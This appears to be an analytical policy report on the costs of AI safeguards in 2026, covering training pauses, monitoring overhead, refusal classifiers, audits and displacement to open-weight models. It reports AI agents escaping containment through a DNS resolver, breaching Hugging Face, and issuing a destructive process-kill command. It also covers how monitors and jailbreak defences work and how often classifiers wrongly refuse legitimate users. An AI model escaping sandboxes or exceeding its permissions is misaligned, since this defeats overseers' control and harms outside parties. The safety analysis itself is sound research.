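| August | The largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Unclear |
| 20 September | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | Resumed on 1 October |
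| 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | A later version was public by November |

The September pause began after an agent escaped containment again, about a month after OpenAI had announced its improved security. Kahn explains that the agent was working on a search task without internet access when it found that it could still reach a DNS resolver, which turns website names into numerical addresses. It used the resolver to send questions to a public chatbot. The job kept running for hours because the automatic shutdown failed, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

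It is unclear what happened to the largest run. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that by 23 October OpenAI had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models. The resumed work may include that run, but OpenAI may also have shrunk, changed or dropped it.

The two training pauses lasted about 25 days in total, or 7% of a year. The full delay was longer, since many jobs involving Astra stayed on hold after the first two weeks. That time was not all lost, because people and computers did other work in the meantime. 杨 reports in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练* that OpenAI moved many researchers and much computing power to monitoring and to alignment research, which tries to make models behave as intended.

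OpenAI says that meeting the new security standards "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no amount in dollars or weeks. 杨 reports that in August OpenAI's executives had no estimate of how long the new procedures would delay its work. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* reports that the company has also described its pauses as a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI has some reason to emphasise these burdens, because they make its commitment to safety look more serious, and some reason to play them down, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

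Part of this delay resulted from having too few safeguards. 杨 reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted the company already had tools that could detect what its agents intended, but had not applied them to the test that led to the Hugging Face attack because it underestimated the system. Any company whose software had broken into another firm's computers would have had to stop and fix the problem, whatever its safety policy.

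The pause may also have helped OpenAI keep researchers. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety group Fathom, told Axios that more of them would have left without it (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*). Several senior safety staff had already left.

Anthropic, by contrast, said on 14 August that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. Both companies could be right, because a laboratory with better containment has less to repair. But avoiding a pause is a saving only if the safeguards work as well as Anthropic thinks. The company was judging its own safeguards, and Axios notes that Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access during tests, after being given internet access by mistake.

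The delay to GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a trade-off between safety and capability. Beaumont reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against unauthorised behaviour. The long-running model also combined persistence with unauthorised behaviour. Earlier models gave up when the sandbox blocked them, which made them less useful but easier to contain. Customers probably lost less than two months, since GPT-6.2 Astra was available by mid-November.

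### What monitoring costs in computing power

In OpenAI's new monitor, small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the short piece of text that a model produces at each step. When a detector finds something suspicious, it passes the case to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. Staff are supposed to pause the job if they can't show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

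OpenAI estimates that its safety monitoring takes roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. Inference means running a model, as opposed to adjusting its parameters. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company did not disclose what share of its computing it monitors, so the total compute used for monitoring is unknown.

If OpenAI monitors half of its inference, the overhead is half of 20%, or 10% of the total. A company that can buy more hardware needs 10% more of it. A company with a fixed amount gets 1/1.10 of its previous output, a loss of about 9%.

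| Share of inference monitored | Extra computing needed | Output lost on fixed hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 2% |
| 25% | 5% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% | 9% |
| 100% | 20% | 17% |

The true share could be well below half. The August rules covered training and evaluations in which models at or above the level of one called Sol use tools, plus all use of Astra with tools. According to The Next Web, an OpenAI spokesperson said the 20% reflects internal research and customers will not pay for it. The figure therefore probably excludes ordinary ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI also says the overhead varies widely between jobs.

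The amount of computing a staged monitor adds depends heavily on how often its first stage raises an alarm. Suppose small detectors add 4% to the computing for a job and pass 4% of its activity to investigators, which use four times as much computing as the activity they examine. The investigators then add 16%, for a total of 20%. If better detectors passed on only 2%, the total would fall to 12%. Engineers can therefore reduce the added computing without examining suspicious activity less carefully, provided the detectors don't start to miss it.

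Monitoring reduces OpenAI's own output more than the pauses do. A job that loses 17% of its output for a year loses 61 days of work, compared with 25 days for both pauses. The 61-day figure treats the whole job as inference, so the real loss is smaller. A company that cared only about its own progress might prefer an occasional shutdown. But the monitor is mainly meant to protect people outside the company, and Hugging Face did not benefit from the computing power OpenAI saved by leaving the July test unmonitored.

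### Limited release and weaker substitutes

The new rules also stop frontier models from using the live internet during training, Campbell (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes an "offline world" that replaces it. A model that practises on stored web pages may be worse at dealing with live ones, and somebody has to build and update the substitute. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much this reduces the models' capability.

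Restrictions on released products affect many more people. In April 2026, Anthropic decided its Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release. It gave the model to selected organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Everyone else had to wait until 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards.

The wait of about two months gave defenders a head start. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. There was less clear evidence that the model was much better at finding flaws in practice, which defenders need to do first. There was therefore a good reason to keep the model from attackers, but the benefit to the selected organisations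 is less certain. Small firms and volunteer software maintainers also need to find flaws, and most of them were presumably not selected.

Fable 5's safeguards send some requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them, so users lose less when the safeguards flag a harmless request by mistake. For example, if the strong model completes 80% of tasks and the weaker one 60%, wrongly diverting one harmless request in 100 would lower the average success rate from 80% to 79.8%. Refusing the same requests would lower it to 79.2%.

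The effect could be much larger for a security researcher whose work looks like an attack. If the safeguards diverted half of that person's requests, the success rate would fall to 70%. Refusing that half instead would cut it to 40%. A request to find a flaw in a program can look the same whether the person wants to repair the program or break into it, so a filter based only on the request can't always separate the two.

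### Requests blocked by mistake

The best published measurements of wrongly blocked requests concern Anthropic's classifiers, separate programs that check conversations for help with dangerous weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first public version. An earlier prototype had resisted thousands of hours of attack but refused too many harmless requests to be usable. The revised version raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing required by 23.7%.

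The 0.38-point increase in refusals came from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals, and it was not statistically significant. But if a service handled 100 million conversations a day, an increase of that size would mean 380,000 extra refusals daily.

When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it said it had cut false alarms to a tenth of their original level and half their level in May, when Claude Opus 4 came out. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) reports that a newer system refused 0.05% of real traffic, about 87% below the 0.38% figure. At 100 million conversations a day, that would still be 50,000 refusals a day.

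These averages don't show how often the classifiers refuse the people most likely to be affected. Suppose that 1% of conversations are about biology and that all the mistaken refusals fall on them. An average of 0.38% then means that the classifiers block 38% of harmless conversations about biology, and even 0.05% means that they block 5%. Real errors are probably less concentrated, but a biologist could still find the product nearly useless even if the published average were excellent. A company could show how these users are affected by publishing separate rates for biologists and security professionals.

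Anthropic has tried to reduce this burden in other ways. Users whose conversations with Sonnet 4.5 were interrupted could continue them with the older Sonnet 4. This option was an early version of the rerouting in Fable 5. Customers in biological research or cybersecurity could also ask to join a list of exempt organisations, which helps a pharmaceutical company with an account manager more than a student or an independent researcher. The exemption also weakens the safeguard slightly, because an attacker who steals an exempt account gets the unfiltered model.

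### What an outside audit costs

Outside assessment costs much less than lost training time, at least at the levels auditors can provide today. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly examine a particular system. At the second, they see more confidential information and look at the company as a whole. At the fourth, they could rule out serious deception by the company.

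Rough estimates from January 2026 put the cost of a basic outside assessment at $300,000–600,000, the next level at about $1 million or more, and the most demanding level at several million dollars a year. Even the last figure is far below the $75 million average for a high-risk medical device in the survey by Makower and colleagues. That figure is largely a guess, however, because, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge, the top two levels of assessment are not yet feasible.

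The cost also depends on how often a company needs a new audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because the company changes the model or the software around it. If a laboratory released six models a year and bought a basic assessment for each, it would pay $1.8 million to $3.6 million. The largest laboratories could easily afford this, but a start-up with a $10 million budget would spend 18–36% of that budget on them.

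Outside audits may be difficult for a large laboratory less because of money than because auditors need access to its secrets and answers from its staff, and few outsiders have the necessary skills. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would examine the company's models and safeguards: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The arrangements include a secure place to work on site, a procedure for disputes, and waiting periods to limit conflicts of interest. Each takes time from people who would otherwise be building or testing models, and an auditor's invoice doesn't include that time.

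### Whether the safeguards have improved

If the pressure to use safeguards leads to better engineering, later versions should protect more or cost less. Anthropic's classifiers provide the best comparison, because researchers measured both:

| Version | Extra refusals or refusal rate | Extra computing | Result of human attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 0.38 points | 23.7% | One universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours |
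| January 2026 | 0.05% | About 1% | No universal jailbreak in about 1,700 hours |

A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets a model to answer a wide range of forbidden questions. On the same hardware, the first version of the safeguard would have cut the number of answers a model could give by about 19%, while the second cuts it by about 1%.

Most of the saving came from a change in design. The newer system first screens every conversation with a test of the model's internal activity that takes very little computing, then runs a larger classifier only on the suspicious ones. A false alarm at the first stage wastes a little computing but doesn't block anyone, so engineers can make that stage very sensitive. OpenAI's monitor has a similar structure, which suggests its 20% overhead could fall too. However, following an agent's actions over several days is harder than checking a conversation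 for dangerous chemistry.

The evidence that protection improved is weaker. If the new version were as easy to break as the old one, with one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, attackers would still have a 63% chance of finding none in 1,700 hours. The two tests also involved different attackers and different rewards. The new version is probably stronger, though, because Cunningham and colleagues designed it to stop kinds of attack that had beaten the old one, such as splitting a harmful question into innocent-looking pieces.

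An independent test supports the idea that safeguards in general are getting harder to break. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, compared two models released six months apart. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first and more than seven hours in the second. That roughly 40-fold increase would discourage many people, but a determined attacker could still get through, since the experts found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested.

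Anthropic's own policy required strong protection against weapons misuse before the company released its most capable models, so it could not simply remove the classifiers. But they wrongly blocked some customers and needed extra processors, which gave the company a reason to make them more accurate and cheaper to run. This seems a good example of a requirement leading to better engineering, because the saving can be traced to a particular design. The improvement would have been less likely if the company had been free to drop the safeguard when it proved expensive.

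OpenAI's record is more mixed. After the long-running model misbehaved, the company replayed some of the same situations with its new monitor in place. The monitor caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be of low severity. That judgement was rather generous in one case, where the model issued a command that would have killed every process it was allowed to kill on its part of the system. The command did no harm only because it timed out.

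OpenAI made the first version of this monitor deliberately cautious, then tuned it to interrupt people less. The company reports no serious circumvention in the first few weeks. But it gives no rates for missed incidents or needless interruptions, so we can't tell how much the tuning reduced protection.

Containment improved more slowly, because each repair addressed the known routes out, and the next agent found another. The August work set training back two weeks and still left the DNS route open. Before resuming in October, OpenAI used its strongest models to attack the new environment. It reports that the models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to confine a program), new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been isolated.

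An agent escaped the August version of OpenAI's containment after about 33 days. If that rate was typical, the new October version would need to run for about 99 days without an escape, until early January 2027, before OpenAI could say with 95% confidence that it was better. But a single escape is a poor basis for estimating a rate, and the models inside will be more capable by then.

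## Whether strict safeguards move AI use to less-assured models

When a laboratory blocks requests or delays a release, some users may move to a model with weaker safeguards, and total harm could rise. Suppose a leading model causes one serious incident per million hours of use, a new safeguard halves that rate, and the alternative model causes five incidents per million hours. The safeguard increases total incidents if more than about 11% of use moves to the alternative. If the alternative causes only two incidents per million hours, the threshold rises to a third.

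This arithmetic treats all users alike, but the people most likely to leave are those whose requests the safeguard blocks. In cybersecurity, they include both attackers and defenders. At worst, every attacker switches to another model while the defenders stay and have requests refused. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London calls this "an asymmetric disadvantage" in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026).

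Strict safeguards could shift AI use in three ways. People can download a model and run it themselves, or turn to a rival laboratory or country with looser standards. A laboratory can also withhold a model from the public but keep using it internally, where fewer outsiders can examine it.

### Why American firms choose downloadable models

Companies can download an open-weight model's parameters, adapt the model and run it on their own servers. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that American businesses increasingly use Chinese open-weight models. The chairs attribute this to the models' low cost, adaptability and performance close to that of the leading American models.

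The committees examined three companies in detail. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb uses adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to help with about 80,000 guest and host exchanges a day. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere built its main coding model, Composer 2, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only when an independent developer identified the underlying model.

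None of this use moved because of safety rules. MeriTalk reported that Airbnb chose Qwen to save money and gain speed, and a filter against hacking or weapons would barely affect a company that summarises customer complaints. Removing the filters wouldn't lower the price much either, since the latest ones need so little computing.

These companies may also have given up less assurance than it seems. The committees accept that running the models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending customers' data directly to China. But a model can have other faults wherever it runs. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder wrote code that was 19% more likely to be hackable when the customer was an American defence contractor. A buyer would miss this fault if their tests didn't mention the customer.

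### When refusals did cause a switch

The best-documented case followed the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its security team wanted to use an AI model to analyse the logs, which meant submitting many real attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the leading models' safeguards blocked these requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually have taken days.

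This is clearly displacement, but it probably reduced harm, as with home-built insulin systems, since the alternative was a much slower analysis.

Cisco Talos, the network company's security research group, says that switching models still delayed the response and that most organisations lack the expertise to switch at all. A refusal during an attack would stall their response. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, advises them to test a suitable open-weight model before they need one. If many do so, refusals will have increased the use of less-assured models even at firms that have never had a request refused.

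One case can't show how common such switches are. GLM-5.2 was already climbing the usage charts on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many models. But it was also cheap and good at programming, and the charts don't record why people chose it.

Attackers also switch models. Cisco Talos reports that state-sponsored groups moved to self-hosted models after companies banned them from the leading ones. The safeguards may still help, because an attacker with a worse model can do less damage. The benefit depends on how much worse the best unrestricted model is than the leading ones.

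The House chairmen argue that the lag is shrinking. In September an American laboratory reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier. The chairmen conclude that nobody can still assume a six-month lag in cybersecurity, but five months is only slightly shorter. On this evidence, restricting a dangerous model gives defenders a useful head start, though they waste part of it if they can't use the model either.

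Most of the safeguards in the leading models don't come with a downloaded one:

| Safeguard | Model on the developer's servers | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse harmful requests | Attackers have to trick the model | Attackers can retrain the model |
| Filters on requests and answers | The developer runs them | The user decides whether to have any |
| Closing accounts after misuse | Possible | Impossible |
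| Withdrawing a flawed version | Possible at once | Old copies can stay in use |

The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that removing the safeguards from Zhipu's model costs a few thousand dollars in computing. A trailing developer can therefore copy a leading developer's safety training and still gain little protection against misuse.

### Rival laboratories and countries

Competition can lower safety standards even if no customers switch models, because one developer's weak safeguards can give others a reason to relax theirs. In 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025).

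OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026 while Anthropic continued training. OpenAI may have lost customers as a result, but any who moved to Anthropic didn't clearly end up with a less-assured model.

Safety methods can also spread between competitors. OpenAI's monitor came some months after Anthropic published a similar two-stage classifier, though OpenAI may have developed the design independently.

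Some business customers want more assurance. ITPro reported that three-quarters of firms had halted AI projects over safety and security concerns. Lehane argues on OpenAI's behalf that a technical lead will matter little if people don't trust the technology enough to adopt it. But in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies predicts that companies will, as always, ignore safety to reduce the initial cost. A regulated bank will probably care more about trust, as Lehane expects, while a start-up short of money will probably care more about the initial cost, as Montgomery expects.

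Chinese models may not remain an easy alternative. The House chairmen report that new licences require some large users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. Firms could keep the copies they have, but those would gradually fall behind newer models.

### Models that stay inside the laboratory

A strict rule for release can stop a laboratory from selling a model but still let it use the model for research. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 were running in OpenAI's own tests, so a rule that applied only to public release would not have stopped them.

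But release rules didn't necessarily cause the internal use, because laboratories test and use their models before release anyway. If stricter rules were shifting use to unreleased models, laboratories would keep models internal for longer, or use them for more internal work, after the rules changed. The laboratories don't publish enough to show whether this has happened.

Rules for internal use would close this gap, and OpenAI already has some of its own. Lehane also wants the law to require companies to notify any organisation whose security their models breach during development. Under SB 53, California already requires large developers to send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

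### Trusted access and common limits

Trusted access, which works much like Anthropic's list of exempt customers, gives a security team a model that refuses less once the team proves its identity. OpenAI gave Hugging Face this access after the attack, but a team has to enrol before an emergency for the scheme to help during one. Still, the scheme directly addresses Hugging Face's problem and seems better than removing the safeguards for everyone.

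One laboratory's strict safeguards do nothing about a careless competitor. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman set out the company's plan for shared capability thresholds. These would be set relative to human abilities, so they could loosen as people and safety methods improved. If every laboratory had to stop at the same point, none would lose customers to a competitor that carried on.

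OpenAI favours perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, for measuring progress towards a limit. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token in a passage, so a lower figure means better prediction. A log-perplexity of 0.69 means that the model gave the correct token a probability of about one half, on a geometric average.

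OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that laboratories commit to stopping training at a first limit until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's monitoring of written reasoning (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He expects important new abilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68–0.7 but does not know what they will be.

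Davidmanheim objects that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with logarithms adding up to 910 for each. A company that splits the passage into 1,300 tokens would report 0.70, while one that splits it into 1,600 would report 0.57 and appear much closer to the limit, or well past it. Dividing by the number of characters instead would solve this. But a model can become more dangerous through better tools or more practice at long tasks without predicting text any better, so perplexity can't be the only measure, and Pachocki's proposal does allow for others.

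Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI hasn't explained who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Developers that didn't sign could also overtake those that did. If the leaders paused for a year, developers five months behind could be ahead for the last seven months. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the House chairmen say much of China's apparent progress comes from extracting the capabilities of American models, and a pause would leave less to extract.

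### National laws and international agreement

A law can bind companies that would never sign a voluntary agreement. Lehane wants the national requirements to cover only the few frontier laboratories, so that the rules don't burden start-ups or become a policy on open-weight models. This would limit the burden, but an American company could still download a foreign model with fewer safeguards.

The House chairmen focus on that problem. They recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, building American open-weight models, and creating an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product. These measures would reduce dependence on China but do less about misuse, because people can also strip the safeguards from an American open-weight model.

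An international agreement could cover both the United States and China. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September, calls for compatible national and international standards, common measurements and shared procedures for reporting incidents. *OpenAI proposes new ways to track AI misalignment risks* (Curi, 2026) reports that the proposal followed talks between the two countries. Shared reporting seems much easier to agree on than a shared limit on capability, because neither side would have to give up a model.

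### Why cooperation may be illegal

All the frontier AI companies have signed a letter called Pacing the Frontier, according to Axios. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

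American antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, even when their purpose is safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. An agreement among AI companies not to build models above a certain capability carries a similar legal risk, because it limits how good a product each company may offer. But courts often allow joint safety standards after weighing their benefits against the lost competition.

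The subscribers also have to prove that the companies agreed on something. Each company may slow down on its own, and Anthropic publicly declined to pause in the same month that OpenAI did, which doesn't help the subscribers' case.

The laboratories disagree about how much antitrust law hinders cooperation on safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about this for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Lobbying Congress for a mandatory limit is legally safer than agreeing on one privately, because American law generally protects companies that jointly petition the government.

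### Data that would settle the question

Platforms like OpenRouter could provide some of the best evidence, because their customers can easily change models. An analyst could compare security work with other programming before and after a laboratory tightened a filter. Suppose the share of requests going to downloadable models rose from 10% to 18% for security work and from 10% to 15% for other programming. The filter would account for about three points of the eight-point rise in security work, and lower prices or better models for the rest. If the requests were independent, about 4,000 in each of the four groups would be enough to detect a three-point difference. Records of customers who received a refusal and switched within minutes would be even better evidence.

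These records would not include companies that run their own copies. Airbnb and DoorDash paid the Chinese developers nothing, so they don't appear in sales figures either. Researchers could ask such companies what they used before and why they changed, and a bill of materials would make the answers easier to check. For withheld models, laboratories would have to publish how long each one was used internally and how much work it did, both before and after a change in the release rules.

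Researchers would also need incident rates for each kind of model. In the example with one incident per million hours, a safeguard that halved the rate but moved 15% of use to another model would raise total harm by about 18% if that model caused five incidents per million hours. If it caused two, total harm would fall by about 28%.
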